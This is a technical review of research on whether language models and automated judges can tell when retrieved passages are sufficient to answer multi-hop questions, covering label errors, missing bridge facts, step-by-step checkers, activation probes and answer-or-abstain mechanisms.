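Some apparent mistakes by judges may be mistakes in the labels. In many tests, a retrieved set counts as insufficient if it lacks the passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov found that, among sets with no marked passage, phi-4 judged 28% of those from the weakest search method to be sufficient and 72% of those from the strongest. Better search methods more often find the answer in a passage that nobody has marked.

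They then checked whether phi-4 had wrongly judged the disputed sets sufficient. They gave the disputed sets from three of the four search methods to a small model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 62–67% of the questions correctly. Without passages, it nearly always abstained, as instructed, so it answered only 1% of the same questions correctly. With the sets that phi-4 had judged insufficient, it answered 23–30% correctly. Many of the disputed sets therefore did contain the answer. The dataset includes many closely related documents, so the problem may be less severe elsewhere.

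Some of the sets labelled "insufficient" probably contained the supposedly missing facts in other passages. This may have lowered Luna's average score of 0.800 on Chen and colleagues' pairs from real searches.

Jain and Garimella found that repeated runs of the same model often gave conflicting verdicts on whether the same passages were sufficient to answer a question. One question was how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million "thanks to" the tour. One reply rated the passage insufficient because the total might include other income, while another rated it sufficient. The share of examples with at least one conflict levelled off after about four runs.

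Disagreement between repeated runs can help identify doubtful labels. *SkillPager* (2026) used a judge to decide whether excerpts from an instruction document were enough for a task, and took the majority of three runs. The judge matched human labels in 85.4% of cases when all three runs agreed and 79.2% when they split two to one. These results are weak evidence because there were only 48 cases of each kind, but they suggest that agreement between runs is far from a guarantee that a label is correct.

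### Changing the question

Jain and Garimella asked Llama 3.1 8B what was missing from the passages instead of whether they were sufficient. The model read the question and passages five times and described any gap it found. A program picked the description most similar to the others, and GPT-4o checked whether the passages contained the supposedly missing information. If they did, the system labelled the passages sufficient.

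They compared this with the direct prompt and with MIGRES, a method that prompts the model to either answer or reply "unanswerable". The table shows some of the accuracies.

| Dataset | Direct prompt | Answer or "unanswerable" | "What is missing?", then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.8% | 85.9% | 89.3% |
| MuSiQue, full set | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
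| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

Asking what was missing helped most on MuSiQue and on questions that require some inference. But this method uses six model calls, five of them to a second model, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement. The direct prompt and MIGRES did about equally well overall, with MIGRES ahead on six of the eleven datasets. Asking the model to judge the passages was therefore not clearly better than inferring a judgment from whether it answered.

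The new method did badly on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval because GPT-4o accepted reasonable inferences that don't count as support in these datasets. In one FaithEval example, the question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage only lists the companies that operate trains there. GPT-4o inferred that the operators probably own the lines, and the system labelled the passage sufficient.

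When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements, its accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. But a judge that always replied "insufficient" would score 100% on the FaithEval examples, because they all came from the dataset's unanswerable setting. The change still shows how much a sufficiency judge depends on what it is told to count as a missing fact.

A numerical scale may not help much either. Lathkar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate its passages from 0 to 1, and used the ratings to decide which questions to send to a more expensive search over a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The ratings had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. However, this measures how well they predicted whether the graph search would give a better answer, not whether the original passages were insufficient. If both searches miss a fact, a low rating is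 correct but counts as an error. Lathkar reports that the ratings helped on single-fact questions but were often high when a bridge fact, one that connects other facts, was missing.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that moving from a three-point to a five-point scale made ratings of qualities such as coherence slightly more reliable, but moving to seven points brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions made the ratings less sensitive to the prompt's wording but barely improved the judge's ability to distinguish good texts from bad ones. Ratings of sufficiency may behave differently, because a single missing fact can make a passage insufficient.

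There is little direct evidence on whether passage order or written reasoning affects a model's ratings. Chen and colleagues shuffled the HotpotQA passages only once, so they did not test whether another order would change the verdict. Their small model did better without written reasoning, but several other things changed too. A proper test would give a strong model the same passages in several orders, with reasoning switched on and off.

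### Asking about the answer instead

NeoQA is a good place to test whether confidence in an answer can replace a judgement of the passages. With invented news, a model should be confident only when the passages are sufficient, apart from lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues tried four methods that start from an answer generated by the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | What it measures | Score on NeoQA |
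|---|---|---|
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.520 |
| Attribution | Whether any single passage entails the answer, according to a separate model | 0.517 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across several sampled answers | 0.505 |
| FLARE | The probability of the least likely token in the answer | 0.503 |

All four were close to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model stays confident in answers that its evidence does not support. But the same model did no better when they asked it about the passages, scoring 0.500 with the yes-or-no probability and 0.514 with the full prompt. The model in the NeoQA test may therefore be too weak to judge these passages, rather than having a specific problem with rating answers.

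Across all six datasets, the yes-or-no probability averaged 0.664 and P(True) averaged 0.635, so asking about the passages had a fairly small advantage. A stronger model might show a larger difference, but Chen and colleagues did not test P(True) on Luna. The better reason not to use answer confidence is that a model can answer correctly and confidently from memory when the passages are insufficient.

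Stated confidence is also often inaccurate, even as a rating of the answer. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and compared it with how often they were right. They used expected calibration error, which groups replies by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. If a model claims 100% confidence in 100 replies and 55 are right, the error is 0.45.

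Calibration error on RefusalBench was 0.406–0.580 for answers and 0.226–0.519 for refusals. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest overall error, 0.286. The errors may be smaller on ordinary questions, because RefusalBench contains many deliberately defective examples and is strict about which refusals count as correct.

A low calibration error would not by itself make the ratings useful. A model that always gave 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would have no calibration error, but its ratings could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Muhamed and colleagues found a similar lack of variation, with the models giving the maximum confidence in more than 73% of their replies although their accuracy was only 40–69%. A developer could not use these ratings to choose which of the maximum-confidence replies to withhold.

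## Why is a missing bridge fact hard to notice?

A set of passages can cover every topic in a question and still lack the fact that connects them. Lathkar gives the example of a question that asks for the birth year of the director of the studio where an artist recorded a debut album. Suppose the search returns three passages. One lists the artist's albums with their release dates. The other two are biographies of studio directors, one born in 1951 and one in 1960, and each names the director's studio. None mentions where the artist recorded the debut album.

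All three passages are relevant, and a checker that looks for the question's topics will find an artist, a debut album, studios, directors and birth years. The gap appears only when the checker splits the question into steps:

| Step | What the passages offer |
|---|---|
| Where did the artist record the debut album? | The album's title and date, but no studio |
| Who directs that studio? | The directors of two studios, with no way to choose between them |
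| When was that director born? | A birth year for each director |

Similarity search tends to produce sets like this because the question names neither the studio nor its director. The search can match only general words such as "studio" and "director", so it may return biographies of people with no connection to the artist. Lathkar classified 200 HotpotQA questions on which a search over a graph of linked facts led to better answers than an ordinary search. In about 60% of them, the ordinary search found passages about two people or things but not the passage connecting them.

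Lathkar reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated passage sets with a missing bridge fact at 0.7–0.9 out of 1, so the system did not go on to the graph search. The appendix doesn't give the number of cases, and the 200 classified questions are sorted by type of failure, not by rating. One worked example elsewhere in the paper has a rating, 0.78, but it was missing the final fact rather than the bridge fact. The question asked for the founding year of the university where a person had taught, and the passages named the university but didn't give the year.

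The 0.7–0.9 range is therefore illustrative rather than measured, but it is plausible because passages that cover most of a chain give the answer some support.

### Guessing the end of the chain

A model can often reach the right answer without the bridge fact. If the search had returned only one director's biography, the passages would contain a single birth year. A model that just looks for a birth year would give that one, and it would be right whenever the search had returned the right director's biography. Adding a second director's biography blocks this shortcut because the model then has to choose between two birth years.

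*StepGap* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) describes a case from MuSiQue in which the question is where the designer of the Peter and Paul Fortress died. The passage describes the fortress as the original citadel of St Petersburg and names Domenico Trezzini as its designer, but it doesn't mention his death. St Petersburg happens to be the right answer, so a model that picks the only city in the passage will be correct. A small checker that Ji and colleagues trained approved this step. It found a relevant quotation but didn't test whether the quotation gave a place of death.

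The same thing can happen when the passages contain both ends of a chain. In the Cold War example, a model can answer "India" without connecting the two dates. A model may also remember the missing link, such as which studio the artist used, and take the rest from the passages.

These shortcuts hide the gap from anyone who scores only final answers, which is one reason Ji and colleagues check each step separately.

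### Missing passages and missing facts

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) reports the largest step-by-step measurement, covering 6,404 hops from 2,417 MuSiQue questions. GPT-4.1 mini worked through each question by asking smaller ones, and a word-matching search fetched three passages each time. For every hop, GPT-4.1 mini also judged whether all the passages found so far contained the answer to the smaller question from MuSiQue's own breakdown, without seeing the expected answer.

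The judge's instructions distinguish a passage on a related topic from one that contains the needed fact. In one of their examples, the question is where Trey Parker was born, and the passage names Parker as a creator of *South Park*. The correct verdict is "no" because the passage doesn't mention his birthplace.

| Hop | Number of hops | Fact present in the passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% |
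| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% |
| All | 6,404 | 49.1% |

Later hops involve people and places that the system can identify only by answering the earlier ones, so one early failure can misdirect every later search. Some of the decline may also come from a change in which questions are counted at each hop, since only the longest ones have a fourth.

Checking only for the answer's wording would have made the passages look adequate more often. The expected answer appeared somewhere in the passages for 59.8% of hops, about 11 percentage points more than the judge accepted. A passage can contain the right name without stating the relation needed to answer the question.

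Mo and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In the first, the search did not return the needed passage. In the second, it returned the passage but the judge could not find the fact in it. They attribute 47% of failures to the second kind (1,749 hops, against 1,962 of the first). If this were right, a test that checked whether the search had found the correct documents would miss almost half of the gaps.

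That share depends heavily on the counting rule. The 47% comes from a loose rule that considers all the passages accumulated for a question. Matching each hop to its own passage leaves only 598 hops that have the passage but not the fact, or about 18% of the hops that the judge called unanswerable. The loose rule adds roughly 1,160 hops to those with a "retrieved" passage, but the judge found the needed fact for only about a dozen of them. The passages credited to these hops were probably needed for other hops.

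Even the 598 may be too high. People checked 200 of the judge's labels, 100 of each kind, and disagreed with 16. In 12 of those cases, the judge had labeled a fact missing when it was there. If 12% of all the "unanswerable" labels were wrong for this reason, about 390 hops would be mislabeled. Such mistakes are most likely where the right passage is present but only implies the fact, so they could account for much of the 598.

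One result fits the larger figure better. When Mo and colleagues searched again, accuracy rose by 8.6 points in cases where the passage had been missing, and by 25.3 points with a method that fetched 20 passages and kept the best three. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points in cases where the passage had supposedly been present but lacked the fact. It is unclear which counting rule they used for this comparison.

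They also searched the rest of the collection for the facts the judge could not find, and report that 97.7% were stated nowhere. They take this to mean that the collection itself has gaps. But MuSiQue's makers built each chain from simple questions that came with passages meant to answer them, so widespread gaps would be surprising. A judge that rejects modest inferences would also produce this result.

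Most of the failed hops probably failed because the search had not found the right passage. In a smaller, uncertain share, the search had found the passage, but it did not state the fact clearly. In either case, the other passages can look relevant enough to make the problem hard to notice.

### Longer chains and a drift towards "unanswerable"

At first sight, models seem to get better at spotting gaps as chains get longer. *IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) tested four models on 400 two-hop, 400 three-hop and 400 four-hop MuSiQue questions. The models received answers to the smaller questions instead of passages, and had to decide whether they could answer the original question. "Full" evidence included the answer to every hop, while "partial" evidence stopped before the end of the chain.

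The table shows how often they were right. The last two columns average the results for full and partial evidence, so a model that always replied "unanswerable" would score 50%.

| Model | Full, 2 hops | Full, 4 hops | Partial, 2 hops | Partial, 4 hops | Average, 2 hops | Average, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 47.3% | 71.3% | 96.5% | 78.9% | 71.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.0% | 78.5% | 71.8% | 97.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
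| GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 58.0% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 67.8% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 88.7% | 83.7% |

Llama's accuracy on partial evidence rose from 71.3% to 96.5%, but its accuracy on full evidence fell from 86.5% to 47.3%. On four-hop questions, it called more than half of the full evidence sets unanswerable. Its average across the two conditions fell by seven points, so it had become more likely to say "unanswerable" without getting better at detecting gaps. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but less, and GPT-3.5's average barely changed.

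A drift towards "unanswerable" explains the whole apparent improvement for three of the four models, all except Mistral. Mistral also rejected more of the complete sets as chains grew longer, but its accuracy improved more on partial evidence than it fell on complete sets, and its average rose by six points.

Yun and Kim suggest that full evidence gets harder to judge as the chain gets longer because the model has more facts to connect. Faults in the evidence could also contribute, since GPT-4o wrote the smaller questions and answers from MuSiQue's annotations, and a longer chain gives GPT-4o more chances to word one badly and break the connection.

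The test also leaves out the hardest case, where only a middle step of the chain is missing. Its partial evidence always lacks the end of the chain. For the studio question, the passages might name the studio and its director but omit the birth year, so a model could reject them by noticing that they contain no year. The test has no equivalent of the original example, where the passages include birth years but not the link to the artist. Partial evidence for a longer question may also lack several steps, which makes the gap easier to see.

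Yun and Kim also asked the models to write a question that would fill the gap, and compared it with the next smaller question in the chain. For GPT-4o, the questions matched in topic 97.9% of the time with two hops and 87.2% with four. For Llama, the rate fell from 81.3% to 70.3%. GPT-4o judged the matches and accepted any question with a similar topic or idea, so a question about the right person but the wrong fact might have passed. Even by this lenient standard, the models located the gap less often in longer chains, although they were more likely to report one.

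### Does one known fact make wrong answers more confident?

Lathkar makes the stronger claim that giving a model one fact from a chain can be worse than giving it none. A model given the studio, for example, might fill in the director and birth year from memory and state the result with more confidence. Lathkar calls this rise in confident wrong answers "anchored confabulation."

The experiment instead measures whether an answer's apparent confidence predicts that graph search will improve on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers each question using passages from an ordinary search, and a program scores how confident the answer sounds, based on how often it hedges and how many names it contains. The question then gets a label of 1 if graph search led to an answer with more word overlap with the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Lathkar's measure, PHC (parametric hallucination confidence), is the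 AUROC of the confidence score as a predictor of this label, so 0.5 means confidence does not predict it. A higher value means graph search tends to do better on questions where the ordinary answer sounds more confident.

Predicting this label is different from predicting whether the answer is false. The label is 0 if both searches lead to completely wrong answers, and it can be 1 if the ordinary answer is right but wordy, because a shorter answer from the graph search can have more overlap.

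To test the effect of partial evidence, Lathkar took 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions and added the correct answers to the smaller questions one at a time:

| Facts supplied | PHC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

The labels were based on the answers given with no added facts, and they did not change even if a supplied fact led Sonnet to correct its answer. With all three facts, the prompt contained the final answer, yet 99 of the 160 questions kept the label that meant the graph search would do better. The fall to 0.536 may therefore only show that the old labels no longer described the new answers.

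The rise of 0.043, from 0.613 to 0.656, is also small. With 99 questions labelled 1 and 61 labelled 0, each value has a standard error of about 0.045. The reported significance tests compare each value with 0.5, not with the value for no supplied facts. Because the same questions appear in both conditions, a direct test of the change could be more sensitive than this rough comparison.

Lathkar repeated the experiment with other models, chain lengths and confidence scores. The second confidence score in the table is also based on features such as the answer's length and whether the answer mentions the names in the question.

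| Test | No facts supplied | One fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, 3 hops (main result) | 0.613 | 0.656 |
| Same answers, second confidence score | 0.616 | 0.589 |
| Sonnet, 3 hops, no passages | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 hops | 0.570 | 0.526 |
| Same answers, second confidence score | 0.614 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 hops | 0.616 | 0.591 |
| Sonnet, 2 hops | 0.682 | 0.676 |
| Sonnet, 4 hops | 0.672 | 0.649 |
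| Sonnet, HotpotQA bridge questions | 0.444 | 0.405 |

The value rose in only two of the nine tests. For Sonnet, rescoring the same answers turned the rise into a fall. In the largest test, HotpotQA with 406 questions, the value started at or below 0.5 and did not rise.

Lathkar offers an explanation for each exception. For instance, the effect might require retrieved passages, and Haiku might need two facts instead of one, since its value with the first confidence score peaked at 0.626 with two facts. These explanations are possible, but when values are this noisy, a peak will usually appear somewhere by chance.

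The proposed "Anchoring Threshold Law" has the same weakness. It puts the peak for a chain of *n* hops at *n*/3 supplied facts, rounded down, which gives zero for two hops and one for three or four. Lathkar tested only those three lengths. The two-hop value was highest with no facts supplied, as the law predicts. The four-hop value was also highest with none, although the law puts its peak at one fact and the main text counts the four-hop result as a "weaker spike". One supplied fact raised the value only for three hops, the result the law was meant to explain. The prediction for six hops is untested.

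Two further checks by Lathkar failed to confirm the pattern. On a second sample of 200 three-hop questions, PHC with no supplied facts was 0.531, not significantly above chance. In the other check, GPT-4o searched repeatedly, and the first extra search should have served as the supplied fact. PHC fell from 0.575 to 0.557.

The average confidence scores are more direct evidence on the claim. With the second scoring method, supplying one fact raised Sonnet's average by 0.022 on questions where the graph search did better and by 0.024 on the others. Sonnet's answers sounded slightly more confident after it received a correct fact, but the increase was no larger on the questions it was handling badly. The other result most favourable to the claim came from GPT-4o. Lathkar sampled three answers per question and measured how much their wording overlapped. Supplying one fact raised the overlap by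 0.027 on questions where the graph search did better and by 0.003 on the rest, but the larger rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

Lathkar also reports that PHC was 0.118 lower when the prompt warned the model that facts were missing. However, Lathkar compared GPT-4o with the warning to Sonnet without it, so the difference between the models could explain the drop.

A better test would count how often a model is both confident and wrong as it receives more of the chain. It could use Lathkar's measure, the share of wrong answers with a confidence score above 0.6. That share was 33% for two-hop questions, 48% for three-hop and 30% for four-hop, but these figures don't show the effect of supplying more of a given chain. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to believe that one correct fact makes confident errors more common.

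### Checking one step at a time

If the gap appears only when the question is split up, it makes sense to check the steps separately. Yun and Kim's system partly does this. It selects relevant sentences from the retrieved documents and asks a language model whether they are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the model writes a follow-up question, which the system uses to select more sentences, for up to five rounds. Two-hop questions took an average of 2.0 rounds and four-hop questions took 3.1.

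The system's answer exactly matched the reference answer for 16.7% of MuSiQue questions. This fell to 11.7% without the sufficiency check and to 8.5% without repeated rounds. Removing the check also increased the selected text from 14% to 21% of the original documents, so the check seems to have helped partly by stopping the system before it collected too many distracting sentences, not only by detecting gaps.

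Mo and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict their judge's verdict on each hop. Its predictions matched the verdict on 79.4% of new hops when it was given the passages, and on 63.6% when it was given only the smaller question. Searching again only at the hops it flagged raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 51.9% to 55.6%. Searching again at every hop took twice as many extra searches and reached 54.6%.

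Checking each step mattered most on three-hop questions. Searching again only at the flagged hops raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while searching again at every hop lowered it by 2.1, probably because the extra passages were distracting. But Mo and colleagues found almost no improvement on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the system already answered 78.8% of questions correctly, even after they retrained the predictor on that dataset.

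StepGap, the checker that Ji and colleagues built, also tries to identify what kind of gap a step has. It reads the model's claim, its search query and the passages, and works through up to five stages:

1. A language model checks whether the step is about the right person or thing and the right relation.
2. If the step claims that the answer cannot be determined, the language model checks whether the passages justify this.
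3. The language model checks that the passages are about the right subject and looks for a supporting quotation of 5–20 words.
4. A separate entailment model checks whether the quotation supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. If the step gives a final answer but has no supporting quotation, the entailment model looks for support in passages from earlier steps.

StepGap has the system retract a claim if the evidence contradicts it and search again if the evidence is irrelevant. If the quotation is on the right subject but does not establish the claim, StepGap labels the step a "missing bridge" and calls for a search for the connecting fact. This label covers a missing final fact, as in the fortress example, as well as a missing link between two hops.

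In another example, the question was whether Heinrich Gerhard Kuhn and Elfie Pertramer came from the same country. A model answered no because it had found that Kuhn was a "British physicist" and Pertramer a German actress. Both were German. StepGap approved the two facts but flagged the conclusion, because "British physicist" does not establish where Kuhn came from. Checking only the individual facts would have missed this gap.

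Ji and colleagues tested StepGap on 181 human-labeled steps from 82 questions and compared it with a checker that used a language model at every stage. The counts below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Checker | Gaps caught, out of 104 | Sound steps wrongly flagged, out of 77 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGap | 76 | 31 | 72.0 |
| Language model only | 74 | 33 | 70.1 |
| Flags every step | 104 | 77 | 73.0 |

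F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of gaps that the checker catches. StepGap caught two more gaps than the language model alone and raised two fewer false alarms, a difference well within the margin of error. A checker that flagged every step would have had a slightly higher F1 than either, so F1 is weak evidence of whether they can tell gaps from sound steps. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on gaps and on sound steps, is more informative because flagging everything scores only 50%. Ji and colleagues report 60.6% for StepGap, though the counts in the table imply about 66%, and at either figure StepGap is better than chance but far from reliable.

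The test provides even less evidence about missing bridges, since only nine of the 181 steps had that label. The annotators also agreed less on this label than on the others, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.71 for irrelevant evidence. The Kuhn example shows how StepGap can catch a missing bridge, but nine cases are too few to estimate how often it does.

StepGap flagged at least one step in 12 of the 13 questions the model answered correctly. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that many right answers rest on incomplete evidence. That may be true, but StepGap also flags about 40% of sound steps. If these errors are independent, it would flag about two-thirds of questions that had no gaps, given an average of 2.2 steps per question.

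Splitting up the work can also make a checker too lenient. One question asked how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, and the passage said that the terminal handled 294,000. The language-model checker objected that a terminal is not an airline, while StepGap accepted the passage. Ji and colleagues count this as a success for StepGap because only one commercial airline operates from the terminal. But the quoted passage does not state that fact, so under a strict definition of sufficient evidence, the fact is a missing bridge and the language-model checker was right to object.

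Ji and colleagues also rewarded models during training for steps that passed StepGap's check and for repairing the gaps it found. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.4% accuracy over three training runs, compared with 32.1% when they rewarded only right answers. With the same settings, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the added rewards, at 25.4% compared with 28.1%. They had tuned the size of the rewards on Qwen, which may be why the method did not help Llama.

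## Do models detect gaps that their answers do not show?

A model that answers from insufficient passages may still have detected that a fact was missing. Researchers look for evidence of this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can also check that text for signs that the model detected the gap.

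### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and each head outputs a list of numbers, *x*. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, turn that list into a probability that the text so far is sufficient:

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

*θ* is a list of weights, one for each number in *x*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If a head output only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1 and 0.5, the total would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Training the probe adjusts *θ* and leaves the language model unchanged.

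Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier could learn to judge the passages itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. It also never tests a probe on activations from a chain of reasoning used to train it, because activations from the same chain resemble each other.

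A successful probe shows that a property is easy to read from the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that this does not establish whether the model uses the property. The activations are computed from the question and the passages, which together determine whether the evidence is sufficient, so it would be surprising if the activations held no information about sufficiency. A successful linear probe also shows that the model has processed this information enough for a weighted sum of the activations to predict sufficiency.

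Some probes used in RAG measure other properties. Chen and colleagues mention UAR, which predicts whether a question needs a search, and Probing-RAG, which predicts whether the answer will be correct.

### Sufficiency as the text accumulates

Xie and colleagues wanted models to stop reading a long text once they had read enough to answer the question. They took six question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and cut each text into ten equal chunks. The model read the first chunk, then the first two, and so on. The researchers labelled the text read so far as insufficient until it included the chunk with the answer or, for multi-hop questions, the last necessary chunk, and as sufficient from then on.

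A probe was trained on every attention head, and the best heads were mostly in the middle layers. The final detector combines classifiers trained on the five best heads. It was compared with a prompt that asks the model whether the text is enough, and with a small model fine-tuned to make the same judgement, which had an F1 of 79.5.

| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
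| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

The probes worked about equally well at every model size, while asking the model whether its passages were sufficient worked much better in larger models. Small models may therefore encode information about sufficiency that their answers don't show.

However, the labels depend heavily on how much text the model has read. The first chunk is usually insufficient, and the full text is always sufficient. Suppose the last necessary chunk is equally likely to be any of the ten, which is roughly how the datasets were balanced. A rule that ignored the content and labeled the text read so far as sufficient from the fourth chunk on would accept seven of the ten stretches in each text. On average, it would correctly accept 4.9 of the 5.5 sufficient stretches, for an F1 of 2 × 4.9/(7 + 5.5), or about 78%.

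The probes beat that rule by 9 to 13 points, so length alone can't explain their scores. But the 14-billion-parameter model's prompted judgements only match the rule, and the two smaller models would have scored higher (about 71) by always replying "yes". The probes' confidence also rises steadily as more text arrives. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that useful information is accumulating, but a probe that tracked length would also become more confident.

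Oddly, multi-hop questions were also no harder for the probes. With the smallest model, F1 was 90.9 on multi-hop questions and 85.7 on the others. If the probes detected whether the facts connect, we would expect them to score lower on multi-hop questions. They may be responding to any new passage that resembles an answer.

If no stretch of text passes the check, the system reads the whole text and answers anyway. Stopping early cut the number of tokens by about a quarter and raised average accuracy from 37.9% to 39.2%, but these gains don't show that the signal could prevent an unsupported answer.

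### Ruling out length and wording

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on six open models in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They built matched pairs of examples from MuSiQue with the same question. To make one example in each pair insufficient, they replaced one supporting paragraph with the most similar paragraph that did not contain the answer to any hop. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

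A classifier using only word counts scored an AUROC of 0.48 on these pairs, no better than chance. Both halves of a pair have the same question, so the model's memory of its answer can't separate them either. Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.84–0.90 on the MuSiQue pairs without any adjustment, and probes trained on MuSiQue scored 0.77–0.90 on SQuAD 2.0.

This is the best evidence here that models detect insufficient passages. It is less clear that they detect a missing connection between facts. The pairs probably include some that lack the final answer and some that lack only a bridge fact, and a probe that detected only missing answers would do well on the first kind. Training a probe on SQuAD 2.0, which only requires it to detect missing answers, seems to be enough to get most of the result.

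The same study also shows that accumulating text can inflate a probe's score. Kamiński and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user reveals one requirement of a task per turn, and trained probes to detect when the model had enough information to proceed. The probes scored about 0.93, but a classifier based on word count did just as well. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes' scores fell to 0.76–0.86. In 74–98% of conversations, probes trained on single questions judged too early that the model had enough information.

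Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran a similar check on questions without passages, using the SelfAware and CREPE datasets. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. The table compares the AUROC of classifiers given only the question's words with that of probes.

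| Test | Words alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.87 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CREPE | 0.59 | 0.69–0.73 |
| MuSiQue pairs, probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.84–0.90 |

Most of the near-perfect score on SelfAware could be achieved from the wording alone. When the wording offered few clues, the probe was still better than chance, but far from reliable. Probes that predict whether an answer will be *correct* also need to be compared with predictions from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that features of the visible text predicted correctness across questions about as well as the activations did. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the activations were clearly better predictors (0.758 against 0.515).

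Wagner also found that signals of answerability differ from signals of correctness. The answerability probe gave similar scores to answerable questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The probability the model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones, but did not separate wrong answers from replies to unanswerable questions. This is another reason not to treat a model's confidence in its answer as a judgement of the evidence.

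Probes are sometimes more useful than prompts, but not always. When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged 57% of the sound ones. Giving the instruction only when the probe flagged a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified. But Kamiński and colleagues found that making a model abstain whenever a probe flagged a problem worked less well than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure. Their probes were trained on other kinds of question, which may have made them less effective.

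### Do these signals affect the answer?

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: MuSiQue with one supporting document removed, SQuAD 2.0, and KUQ. KUQ has no passages and contains questions about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems.

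Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues take the highest score among tokens that would start an answer and subtract the highest score among 17 tokens that usually start an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the margin agreed with the full response 97.6% of the time.

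The margin tended to be higher on answerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.81, so the models' readiness to answer did depend on the evidence. But the models still made many errors, and the kind of error differed between datasets. These are averages over the ten models:

| Dataset | About to answer, unanswerable question | About to abstain, answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 32.8% | 24.3% |
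| SQuAD 2.0 | 38.7% | 22.1% |
| MuSiQue | 10.2% | 41.9% |

On MuSiQue, the closest of the three datasets to multi-hop RAG, the models' main error was refusing to answer questions labeled answerable. Some of those refusals may be justified, since some of these questions lack evidence. Even so, the models were not generally reluctant to abstain there, although the paper's subtitle is about why models "hallucinate instead of abstaining".

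To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each of 72 to 87 promising attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main part of a layer) per model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. They call a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the push to open, and "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the push to close. Together, the two kinds made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

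The components that promote committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up early and that later warnings are often too weak to reverse it.

The labels don't fit this explanation well. The training opens a gate if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether those contributions are positive or negative. Suppose a component adds 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. It would push the model towards abstaining when it should, but the procedure would keep its gate open and label it commitment-promoting. According to the paper's appendix, the labels don't depend on whether a component pushes towards answering or abstaining.

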